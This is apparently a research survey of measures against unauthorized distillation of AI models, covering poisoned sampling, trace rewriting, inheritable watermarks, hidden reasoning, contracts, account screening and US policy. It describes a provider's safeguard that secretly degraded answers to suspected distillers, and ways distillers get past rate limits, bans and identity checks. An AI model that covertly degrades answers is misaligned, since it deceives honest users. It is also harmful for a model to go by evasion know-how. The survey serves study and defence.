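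$$p'(a) \propto p(a)^{1-\gamma}\, s(a)^{\gamma}$$

Suppose again that the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "therefore" 25% and "but" 5%, and that the proxy gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, a setting from the paper's experiments, the teacher's new probabilities are about 54%, 24% and 22%, so it writes "but" more than four times as often. The student learns less well when not to write "but", and the customer gets somewhat worse reasoning.

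A provider can have another model rewrite the teacher's finished trace instead of changing how the teacher writes. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to keep each answer correct but make the reasoning less useful for training. To find the best instruction, they had a model propose several, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and gave the model the scores before it proposed more. They also tried altering traces by calculating which small changes would make them hardest for a proxy student to learn from, but this was less effective than the written instructions.

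At least one company has altered its text in a commercial product. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of source code leaked from Claude Code in March 2026, which showed that Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of invented tools to a session's instructions. This was presumably meant to contaminate recorded sessions, so that a student model trained on them would learn about tools that do not exist.

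### How well the measures worked in tests

Jiang tested three kinds of defence, at nine settings in total: paraphrasing responses, planting wrong answers, and withholding part of the text. The table shows maths scores for the stronger settings. The last column gives the scores of the altered responses themselves, which show the quality an honest customer would get.

| Measure | Student trained on the responses | Responses as customers receive them |
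|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4% | 72% |
| Wrong answers in 30% of responses | 66.6% | 60% |
| Responses cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68% |
| Worked steps removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing, wrong answers and cut-offs all hurt the customer more than the distiller. None of the nine settings changed the student's coding score much. It stayed between 89.0% and 93.9%, compared with 91.5% when the responses were unaltered. Jiang's distiller was simple, so measures that failed against it would probably also fail against a more careful one. However, the student and teacher came from the same family of models, and distillation between families may be easier to disrupt.

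Removing the worked steps is the only measure that clearly worked, but Jiang sees it as a harsh trade-off because it ruined the teacher's own maths. The teacher's accuracy of 12.6% is odd, though. Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer, so the procedure probably often deleted the answer too, or left it in a form that the grading program didn't recognise. If so, the student trained on many responses without a usable answer, and its fall to 31.4% overstates the effect of removing the reasoning. A provider that hides a separate trace still returns a complete answer, so its customers would lose far less accuracy.

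Allouah and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with Product of Experts. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1, and the student was their usual 3-billion-weight Llama model. They trained one student on the traces as the teacher produced them and another that adapted to the defense. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Problems | Teacher's sampling | Teacher's accuracy | Simple student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
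|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | Ordinary | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the simple student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by 5. The adaptive student lost only 5 points, the same as the teacher. Product of Experts did slightly better, with the adaptive student losing 7 points and the teacher 6. A provider facing an adaptive distiller would slow its service and give its own customers more wrong answers while barely gaining on the distiller. The MATH results are less informative, because even the unaltered traces got the adaptive student only to 15%.

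Accuracy also doesn't capture whether a person can follow the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. More of the Product of Experts traces got high marks, and they stayed much closer to the unaltered teacher's. A human who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with Claude's marks.

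Ma and colleagues reported much stronger results for rewriting. Students trained on the rewritten traces solved fewer than 20% of the problems in either collection, and the best instruction reduced a student's accuracy by as much as 61.3%. More capable students lost more accuracy. The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The students' losses seem to contradict Jiang, whose paraphrased responses taught the student as well as the originals. The results probably differ because Jiang asked the paraphraser to preserve the content, while Ma and colleagues asked the rewriter to make it less useful for training.

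However, the gain in the teacher's accuracy is misleading, because the rewriter corrected the teacher's mistakes. The rewriter was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many weights as the 7-billion-weight teacher. A company that sells its best model has no stronger one to do the rewriting, so it would have to use a weaker model, which might add mistakes, or pay to run its best model twice. Ma and colleagues say their method keeps the traces coherent, but Allouah and colleagues found that it can significantly reduce the traces' quality.

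Ma and colleagues tested two ways a distiller might try to undo the rewriting, and both made the student model worse. Testing these is better than assuming the distiller won't try, but they chose the countermeasures themselves, and a lab that has already paid for the traces has more reason than they did to look for a better one.

Libon and colleagues argue that researchers can't meaningfully claim a defense works without saying what the distiller can do. They suggest specifying how many requests it can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. Requests and prompts need separate limits because good prompts are expensive to write, while an extra request costs little. Most earlier tests gave the distiller exactly one request per prompt, only because of the size of the benchmark.

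Libon and colleagues then repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling, with the same models and problems, under different assumptions. They used only settings at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. Under the original assumptions, the stronger settings had left the student worse than if it had never seen the traces, but simple processing of the same traces lifted it above that level. With a larger budget of requests, the student recovered almost fully at the three weakest settings. When they also changed one feature of the API, it did so at all five settings they tried. They report that the defense can appear to reduce the student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent, depending on these assumptions.

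Libon and colleagues propose that a test should allow the distiller at least as many requests as an honest customer would need to get a good answer. If a defense makes the teacher wrong more often, customers will ask again more often, so a stronger defense justifies a larger budget for the distiller. This is a sensible minimum, though a lab with thousands of accounts could go well beyond it. The history of machine-learning security supports their caution. They point out that defenses against manipulated images and against jailbreaks had seemed strong in tests with a fixed attacker, but researchers later broke them.

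The evidence is also narrow. Ma and colleagues, Allouah and colleagues, and Libon and colleagues all used the same 7-billion-weight teacher and tested mainly on school and competition maths. Of the four, only Jiang tested coding, and no measure protected it. American companies mostly accuse distillers of targeting coding and agent tasks, so the published tests give little reason to think that altering text would protect those skills. Hiding traces also has limits, since the students in earlier experiments still learned something from summaries and answers alone.

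### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark could help a provider prove distillation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. The provider hides a pattern in its model's responses, a student model trained on them picks up the pattern, and the provider later tests a suspect model for it.

The best-known kind of watermark is statistical. The teacher slightly favors a secret set of tokens, so its text contains more of them than chance would predict. This pattern can identify the teacher's text, but it often fades when a student is trained on that text. When Ma and colleagues tried this kind of watermark with two Llama students, they detected almost nothing. With five test questions per trial, an older method that swaps words for synonyms flagged the distilled models at least 94% of the time, but in 76% to 80% of trials it also flagged models that had not been distilled from the teacher.

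Ma and colleagues' own watermark is a meaningless association, such as an invented rule that a certain odd word equals a certain number. The rewriter works it into 10% of the traces, and the student learns it along with the maths. To check a suspect model, the provider asks it questions containing the odd word and looks for the number in its answers. With five questions, they detected the watermark in every trial with a student of 8 billion weights, in 98% of trials with one of 1.5 billion, and in 55% with one of 3 billion. With 20 questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials for all three. Models not trained on the watermarked traces triggered a false alarm in 2% of trials in one setting and none in the others. The watermark survived three attempts to remove it, and each attempt made the student worse at maths.

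This is consistent with Mansurov and colleagues' finding that a teacher's backdoor did not pass to students through text. Their teachers' ordinary responses never mentioned the trigger, so the students had no examples to learn from, whereas Ma and colleagues wrote the association into the training text itself.

Proving a case against a real company would be harder. Each false-alarm rate comes from 100 trials, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. That is too high to support a serious accusation on its own, although a provider could use several independent watermarks. A positive test also doesn't show who collected the text. A lab might have found marked responses on the web or bought them from a vendor, although an accident becomes less plausible the more marked examples it trained on. The method can't expose a lab that used the model only to grade its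 own student's work, because that student never trains on the marked text. A provider that hides its traces would have to put the watermark in its summaries or answers, where honest customers would encounter the strange rule.

Most of the accused labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can test those models without the labs' cooperation. A company that found its watermark in one of them could let others repeat the test, whereas it can't easily publish its customers' account records.

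### What customers and outside researchers lose

Customers mainly lose the ability to see why a model went wrong. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, its trace may show which instruction it misread, so a developer can fix that instruction. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his saved sessions for Claude's reasoning and finding 600 characters of encrypted text instead. A summary helps, but it is another model's account of the reasoning, and the customer can't tell what it leaves out. Anthropic also charges for all the hidden tokens, though customers can't check what they contain.

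Honest users can also get worse answers without knowing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could secretly degrade or alter answers to requests that looked like distillation, according to WinBuzzer (2026). OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reports that the safeguards also affected researchers. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The company now passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user each time. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the system.

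Users objected to the secrecy of the original safeguard, but that secrecy made it more effective. A distiller that doesn't know which answers are bad will train on them. If a notice identifies them, the distiller can discard them, so a provider that discloses its measures loses some protection. Disclosure is still probably the better choice for a company whose customers use its answers in medical or financial work, since a deliberately degraded answer could do real harm if the system mistook the customer for a distiller.

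The safeguards also complicated independent testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer. To measure Fable's own performance, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that the weaker model had done. Otherwise, their scores would have reflected a mixture of the two models.

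Outside researchers can still read the reasoning traces of open-weight models, but not those of the most capable closed models. If one of these closed models considered deceiving a user and didn't mention it in its answer, researchers would have to rely on the provider to notice and report it. With earlier versions of Claude and Gemini, they could have read the traces themselves.

Developers can still read the traces they hide from customers. Anthropic holds the key to Claude's encrypted reasoning, and OpenAI originally argued that keeping o1's traces private would make them more reliable for monitoring. That is reasonable, since a company that publishes its model's reasoning has a motive to train that reasoning to look good. But keeping traces private also protects the company's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose matters more to the company. Providers could reduce this conflict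 by letting independent researchers read traces under contract. McCanna notes that Anthropic already requires an enterprise agreement for access to the full reasoning, so a similar arrangement for safety research seems feasible.

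## Terms of service, account checks and restricted access

Hiding or altering text only limits what a customer can learn from it, so providers also try to keep distillers from becoming customers. They ban distillation in their contracts, check who is opening accounts, watch the traffic and sometimes withhold their strongest models from the public.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar individual users from using ChatGPT's output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its *Education Terms* contain the same ban. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses and API customers, dated May 2025, is more detailed. It allows them to use outputs to build a model meant mainly for sorting or classifying data, provided they don't distribute or sell it, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models on its platform. It also forbids "model extraction" as a kind of reverse engineering,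 and bars customers from buying or selling API keys.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training a competing model, or to help anyone else do so. This ban is broader than OpenAI's because it covers products as well as models. Both bans probably apply even if a lab only has the company's model grade its student model's work, since Anthropic's covers any use of Claude to build a competitor, and OpenAI's covers the use of outputs, which include grades.

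The broadest ban is in the general terms that Google (2026) put into effect on 30 July. Users may not take AI-generated content from its services "to develop machine learning models or related AI technology", whether or not the result competes with Google. Read literally, this rule bars a student from training a spam filter on Gemini's answers. For developers using the API, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out only developing models that compete with its services and trying to extract or replicate Google's own models. The API terms override the general ones where they conflict, but a narrow ban doesn't clearly conflict with a broad one. A university group that repeated the s1 experiment with Gemini could therefore comply with the API terms but breach the general ones.

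OpenAI and Anthropic do not define competition in their terms of service. Both sell general-purpose assistants, so almost any language model could count as a competitor. An engineer at another AI company who asks ChatGPT to fix a bug in training code is arguably using output to develop a rival model. OpenAI presumably doesn't pursue such cases, but honest customers have to guess which uses it will tolerate.

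### What a company can claim for a breach

A provider's quickest remedy is to close the account. Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules, and OpenAI can do so for any violation. Google can suspend customers for material or repeated breaches, among other grounds, and usually gives notice first.

Damages are possible in principle, but the contracts treat them very differently.

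| Contract | Forbidden | Limits on what the customer could owe | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses and API | Competing models, with two exceptions | 12 months' payments, unless the breach was grossly negligent or wilful; lost profits allowed | Arbitration |
| OpenAI, individuals | Competing models | None stated | Arbitration |
| Anthropic, commercial | Competing products, services and models | 12 months' fees; lost profits excluded | Arbitration |
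| Google, general | Any machine-learning model | None stated | California courts |

The liability limits in Anthropic's terms are surprisingly generous to distillers. At list prices, the February campaigns would have cost between about $1 million and $20 million, and Anthropic could recover at most roughly that amount for the breach. It also couldn't claim the profits it lost to a cheaper rival, the main harm it complains about. The limits protect Anthropic from its customers too, which is probably why it included them. Anthropic might avoid them by suing for fraud over the false identities, because California law, which governs most of its contracts, generally doesn't let people limit their liability for their own fraud.

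OpenAI's business contract is much better suited to this kind of case. A covert campaign lasting months would very likely count as wilful, which would remove the cap. But OpenAI would still have to prove how much profit it lost because a rival distilled its model, rather than because of the rival's own research and lower prices. Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to any large Chinese model, so an arbitrator would have little evidence for setting the amount.

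Both companies can also ask a court to order a customer to stop. An order could end a campaign by a company within the court's reach, but it would do little about a finished model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Parties abroad, resellers and buyers of transcripts

Anthropic's contract takes effect when a customer first accepts it or uses the service, so a lab that opens accounts under false names has still agreed to it. Anthropic would have to prove that the lab was behind the accounts, then take the dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco. Arbitration helps against a Chinese company because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. China and the United States have no similar treaty for court judgments, so Google, which sends disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, could have more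 trouble collecting. Chinese courts can still refuse an award they find contrary to public policy, and a case against a leading Chinese AI company would test their independence.

The case is harder if the lab went through a reseller, because the reseller, not the lab, made the contract. Anthropic forbids unapproved resale and makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so it would have an easy claim against the reseller. That claim may be worthless if the reseller is a shell company that paid with stolen cards. To hold the lab liable, Anthropic would have to show that the reseller was acting on the lab's behalf, or that the lab knowingly persuaded the reseller to break the contract.

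Someone who uses a stolen API key has not meaningfully agreed to the provider's terms. The contract is with the customer whose key was stolen, and it makes that customer responsible for the fees charged to the account.

Contract law offers the least protection against a lab that buys transcripts. Hartford argues in a blog post, *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, that because OpenAI gives users ownership of their outputs, they can license them to others, who can train competing models on them without being bound by OpenAI's restrictions. The post isn't a legal authority, but its basic point is sound, since a contract doesn't normally bind people who aren't party to it. The seller faces more legal risk. Anthropic bars customers from supporting someone else's attempt to train a competing model, so an app that knowingly sold its users' conversations to a rival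 lab would probably be in breach. The case would be less clear if the app sold them to a data vendor without asking where they would end up.

### Copyright

Copyright applies even to people who never accepted the terms of service, but a model's answers may not have an owner. American law requires a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture that the applicant said an AI had made by itself. A customer who writes part of a text or substantially edits it may own that contribution. Chinese law may be more generous, since a Beijing court ruled in 2023 that a man held the copyright in an image he had generated with AI, but that decision favored the system's user, not its maker.

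The providers have also given away whatever rights they have in their models' outputs. OpenAI transfers them to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership of original content its services generate. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with the contract, so a distiller who broke it may never have received them. That would matter only if there were any rights to keep, and Anthropic's contract transfers them only "if any" exist.

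Even a provider that owned its outputs would have to argue that training on them is illegal, which is awkward for companies that defend their own training on other people's work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on other people's work is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. It argued that training is a way of analysing the statistical relationships between words and doesn't prevent the sale of the originals. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York.

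The best precedent for a provider would be *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross trained a legal search tool on material derived from its competitor's summaries of court decisions, and a federal judge rejected its claim of fair use, partly because the tool competed with the original. Ross appealed. If OpenAI or Anthropic relied on that reasoning against DeepSeek, publishers would use the same reasoning against them. Computer Weekly asked both companies and Google how the Chinese labs' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and none replied. One real difference is that the Chinese labs lied about who they were and broke a contract, but that doesn't support Google's description of distillation as effectively "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft".

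Copyright law can also weaken a contract claim. US law stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and in 2024 a federal judge in California used that rule to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from its site. A distiller could argue that a ban on reusing text that nobody owns is equivalent to copyright. The provider would reply that the customer made a promise in return for access, and courts often accept that argument.

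### Trade secrets

US trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids acquiring it by "improper means". The statute counts misrepresentation as improper but permits reverse engineering. A distiller's use of false names or hidden locations therefore strengthens the provider's case, though the distiller can argue that asking questions and studying the answers is reverse engineering.

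A life insurance quotation service won a dispute of this kind. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), competitors had used a bot to collect tens of millions of quotes that anyone could request for free. The appeals court held that the public availability of the quotes did not settle the matter, because a bot could take far more of them than any human could. A distiller resembles that bot in some ways, but an AI company sells its API so that software can send huge numbers of requests, so volume alone can't be improper. The bot also copied part of a secret database, whereas the distiller's student model ends up with different weights.

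To bring a trade-secret claim, a provider would have to identify exactly which secret the distiller took. The model's answers are a poor candidate because the provider sends them to customers. Anthropic's contract also treats inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information, which makes it difficult for Anthropic to claim them as its own secret. Hidden reasoning traces are a much better candidate. A company that encrypts and withholds them has plainly tried to keep them secret, and a lab that tricks the model into revealing them can hardly say it was using the product as intended. Trade-secret law is therefore likely to be more useful against extracting traces than against ordinary distillation, although courts could disagree.

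### Computer-misuse law

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the relevant part of the law by searching a database for a forbidden purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. A distiller with a valid account could likewise argue that the provider had given it access, even though its purpose was forbidden.

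The argument fails if the distiller used stolen keys, and it weakens after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company was no longer authorised to use Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A lab that received such a letter and returned through new accounts would be in a similar position. The provider couldn't recover damages for the rival's new model, because the law mainly covers the costs of investigating and repairing the intrusion and revenue lost while a service is down.

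Contract is probably the strongest legal theory against a distiller, judging by LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from the site. An appeals court thought the copying probably didn't violate the federal anti-hacking law, but LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. However, hiQ was an American company that used its own name, and a contract may be harder to enforce against a distiller that is abroad or hides its identity.

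When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February, it listed four responses: detection, information sharing, access controls and product changes. It did not list a lawsuit. If it sued, Anthropic would have to give the defendants evidence of how it had identified them, which would help them hide better next time. It would also have to prove claims about training that it can mostly only infer from their requests. It can accuse the labs in public and ask Congress for penalties without doing either.

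### Checking who the customer is

All three companies sell access only in certain countries. A Chinese company can easily get round a ban based on location by using an intermediary, or it can sign up through an office in Singapore. Since September 2025 Anthropic has therefore also refused any company more than half owned by companies in places it doesn't serve, including subsidiaries of Chinese companies abroad. This threshold is easy to apply but also easy to plan around, since a company that is 49% Chinese-owned falls outside it.

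Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. If Anthropic had applied that rule to each of the 24,000 accounts it described in February, the labs would have needed 24,000 people's IDs to open them all within three months, or 6,000 to open them over a year. Resellers can still get around the checks by buying IDs or paying people to lend theirs.

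Anthropic's contract requires customers to help it verify their identity and use of the service. The company has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security-research programs and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Providers offer these groups easy access because such customers often can't pay full price or produce much paperwork, so stricter checks are hardest on the people the easy access was meant to help.

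Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make, are cruder. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account sent around 850 requests a day. A limit of 100 would have forced the operators to use about 30,000 accounts a day instead of 3,500. But it would also restrict an honest programmer to two repairs a day if their coding agent needs 50 requests for a typical repair. Agents have made heavy automated use normal, so providers can no longer treat it as suspicious in itself.

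### Finding distillers in the traffic

A provider can look for patterns that honest customers rarely produce, such as the repetitive, narrowly focused prompts that Anthropic reported. Anthropic has built classifiers that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary, and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. Google noticed one campaign partly because its prompts appeared designed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

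Distillers are hard to flag accurately because they are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and a classifier that catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare offence. Evidence that links accounts is therefore very important. An honest customer may occasionally send repetitive prompts, but 200 unrelated customers are much less likely to send the same ones at the same times and pay with the same card.

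Academic researchers are particularly likely to be mistaken for distillers, because testing a model for bias or measuring its ability in maths also involves sending thousands of similar prompts and saving every answer. OpenAI and Google let users appeal against a suspension. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to notify business customers in writing and to restore their access once they have fixed the problem. It accepts no liability for their losses in the meantime, so a small company whose product runs on Claude could lose its customers over a false alarm and have no claim for compensation.

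Banning accounts also achieves little if new ones are cheap. Suppose replacing an account costs $20 and each exchange contains 10,000 tokens at $25 per million, or 25 cents' worth of output. An account that sends 850 requests a day for a week before the provider bans it collects about $1,500 worth of text, so replacing it adds only about 1% to the bill. If the provider bans it within an hour, it collects about $9 worth, and replacing it more than triples the total cost. How quickly a provider bans accounts therefore matters more than how many bans it announces. But a provider that acts within an hour has less evidence and will make more mistakes.

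### Sharing information between rival labs

A distiller that loses access to one company's model can move to another's, as Moonshot reportedly did when Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to distil. Providers therefore have a reason to warn one another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and that other companies' observations helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. Cloud companies also sell access to these models, so a distiller can split its requests between them and the model's developer, and each then sees only some of the requests.

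In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member labs had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. Its later brief on distillation shows that they see the practice as a shared problem, though it's unclear how much they tell each other about particular customers.

The labs' own contracts also affect what they can share. Once OpenAI has suspended or terminated a customer, it may share information about prompts and outputs that broke its rules if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else. Anthropic's contract treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information and lets Anthropic pass them only to its own staff, agents and advisers, unless the law requires wider disclosure. Subject to privacy law, Anthropic can probably share payment details and network addresses more easily than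 the text of requests, and a network address is more useful to another lab than a prompt about data analysis.

American antitrust law also limits how developers can work together against distillation, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate it. Sharing information about distillation is riskier because the suspects are competitors too. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged evidence and each decided separately whom to serve, they would probably not break the law. If they agreed together to cut off a developer, it could accuse them of a boycott. Agreements about how much reasoning to show, or when to release a model, would be even riskier because they would reduce competition for every customer.

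A shared blacklist could also hurt developers who have done nothing wrong. A start-up that one provider mistook for a distiller could lose all of its best suppliers on the same day, without learning who had accused it or why. Companies outside China might be listed too, since Elon Musk has admitted that xAI used OpenAI's output for training.

In April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation, help companies coordinate against it and develop best practices. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, calls these steps reasonable but expects them to fail because Chinese labs value the technology too much to give up. Companies that coordinate also still face antitrust risk. Officials can decline to bring a case, but a White House memo can't stop a company that loses its access from suing.

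### Holding the best model back

Distilling a model requires seeing its outputs, so a developer can guard against it by keeping its strongest model in-house or selling it first to a short list of vetted customers. This approach, called staged release, also solves several of the legal problems. A provider with 50 vetted customers knows their real names, can examine each one's traffic by hand, and can sue them in a court they can't ignore. Those customers also risk losing valuable access if they break the terms.

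According to Dean, Google distils some larger Gemini models that it never releases into its cheap Flash line, so customers get much of the benefit without access to the teacher. A rival can still distil Flash, and might not lose much by doing so, since in Lambert's experience the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models more tightly than Fable, and in September it linked only one of the campaigns it described, Zhipu's, to either Mythos or Fable. This is weak evidence that restriction works, because Fable was new and expensive and most of the campaigns began before or soon after its release. Distillers may have preferred Opus for those reasons.

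Holding a model back is expensive. Suppose a model would earn $1 billion a month for the eight months before its successor arrives, and a rival needs four months of access to produce a copy that takes 20% of its sales. Releasing the model to everyone at once earns $7.2 billion. Limiting it to vetted customers for the first three months, at a tenth of the revenue, earns $5.1 billion. In this example, the copy would have to take 90% of sales for the two options to earn the same. The delay would be worth more if it let the developer sell the model for longer or use its head start to build a better successor. But sales lost to copies would rarely justify a long delay on their own, and a company that does delay probably has other reasons, such as concern about misuse.

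*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, who thinks doubts about Anthropic's future profits would matter more to investors than its new status as a strategic asset. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, compares a distilled model to a used car. He argues that businesses that can afford the new one will want it, and that American companies in particular don't yet trust Chinese models. If he is right, copies take few of the highest-paying customers, and the case for holding models back is weaker still.

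Restricted access also harms the public. Universities, small companies and people in countries without approved customers would have to use weaker models while large, well-connected firms used the best ones. Independent researchers would find it harder to check a developer's safety claims, because the developer would decide who could test the model. It could reserve some places for outside testers, but it would still choose them and might not invite back those whose findings embarrassed it.

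## What governments have done and the dispute over it

A company can close a distiller's account, but only the US government can cut a foreign lab off from American chips, banks and suppliers. In 2026 the government accused Chinese labs of distilling American models, threatened them with sanctions and, in November, restricted the computing power they can rent abroad. By early December it did not appear to have punished any company for distillation itself.

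### The April memorandum

Besides its promises on information sharing, coordination and best practices, Michael Kratsios's April memo, formally National Security and Technology Memorandum NSTM-4, commits the government to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) notes that the memo took effect on 23 April, the day Kratsios issued it. It has little legal force. The Next Web describes it as a policy statement, and it imposes no duty on AI companies and no penalty on anyone.

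Kratsios wrote that distilled copies do not fully match the originals, but that they let foreign companies release products that do about as well on selected benchmarks for less money. This fits the published experiments, in which students came much closer to their teachers on competition maths than on graduate science. He also warned that distillers can remove a model's security protocols and the mechanisms meant to keep it neutral and truthful. The experiments on small models support the safety claim, with exceptions, but did not test neutrality.

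As IAPS points out, the memo accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, including making open-weight models. IAPS and Uren criticize the memo for leaving out chips. IAPS also wanted the White House to name the legal powers it would use against distillers. Uren compares the promised measures to those that failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft, and suspects that Kratsios avoided chips because Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping.

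The State Department then told American diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". In June, a presidential memorandum called NSPM-11 directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and protect them from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Like NSTM-4, it instructs American officials but takes no direct action against the distillers.

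### The bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act goes further. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later, update its findings every year for three years and publish a list of attackers.

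A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with American goods, software or technology. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze a company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, but would not have to. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the government leverage, because it can withhold penalties if a lab stops. An administration that cares more about a trade deal could also do nothing.

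IAPS proposed several amendments. One would bar federal agencies from using models made by the companies the government identifies, with exceptions for national security and research. Another would have Congress define model extraction as trade-secret theft, allowing sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. That would be a big change, because a provider can hardly claim that answers it sends to paying customers are secret, and might well lose that argument in court.

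In the Senate, Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim have put forward their own bill. Just Security expected that Congress might attach the House bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which would greatly improve its chances of passing. A committee vote has no legal effect, and any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Threats without listings

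Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July prompted the sharpest threats. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Fox Business on 21 July that the government could sanction foreign developers for stealing from American companies. According to MeriTalk, he also said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A deliberate watermark, like the one Ma and colleagues tested, would be strong evidence of distillation. But Bessent may have meant only familiar phrases or a model calling itself Claude, which are much weaker evidence.

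A day or two later he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms conduct covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. The threat was less credible than it sounded because the Commerce Department had nearly stopped adding companies to the Entity List. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) calculates that the department added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI and Memory Chip Firms* (Miller, 2026) reports that Washington had put off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid angering Beijing. This is a short item on a markets website and weak evidence by itself, but it would explain why CSIS found no recent additions.

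When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in mid-November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's. In early December, VOA listed the companies' safeguards and the new chip rule as the pressures on Zhipu and Moonshot, and did not mention sanctions. If the government had punished a well-known lab for distillation, both outlets would very probably have reported it.

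SenseTime and Zhipu, two of the companies Anthropic accused, were already on the Entity List for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Anthropic says Zhipu collected millions of Claude's answers in the summer of 2026. A listing can make chips harder to get, but it evidently does not stop a company from finding a reseller.

The government's tools differ a good deal in what they would stop.

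| Tool | What it restricts | Effect on buying a model's answers | Use against the accused labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports of American goods, software and technology | Little | SenseTime and Zhipu, for other reasons |
| Blocking sanctions under IEEPA | Nearly all dealings with Americans, including services | Would make it illegal to serve the lab | None reported over distillation |
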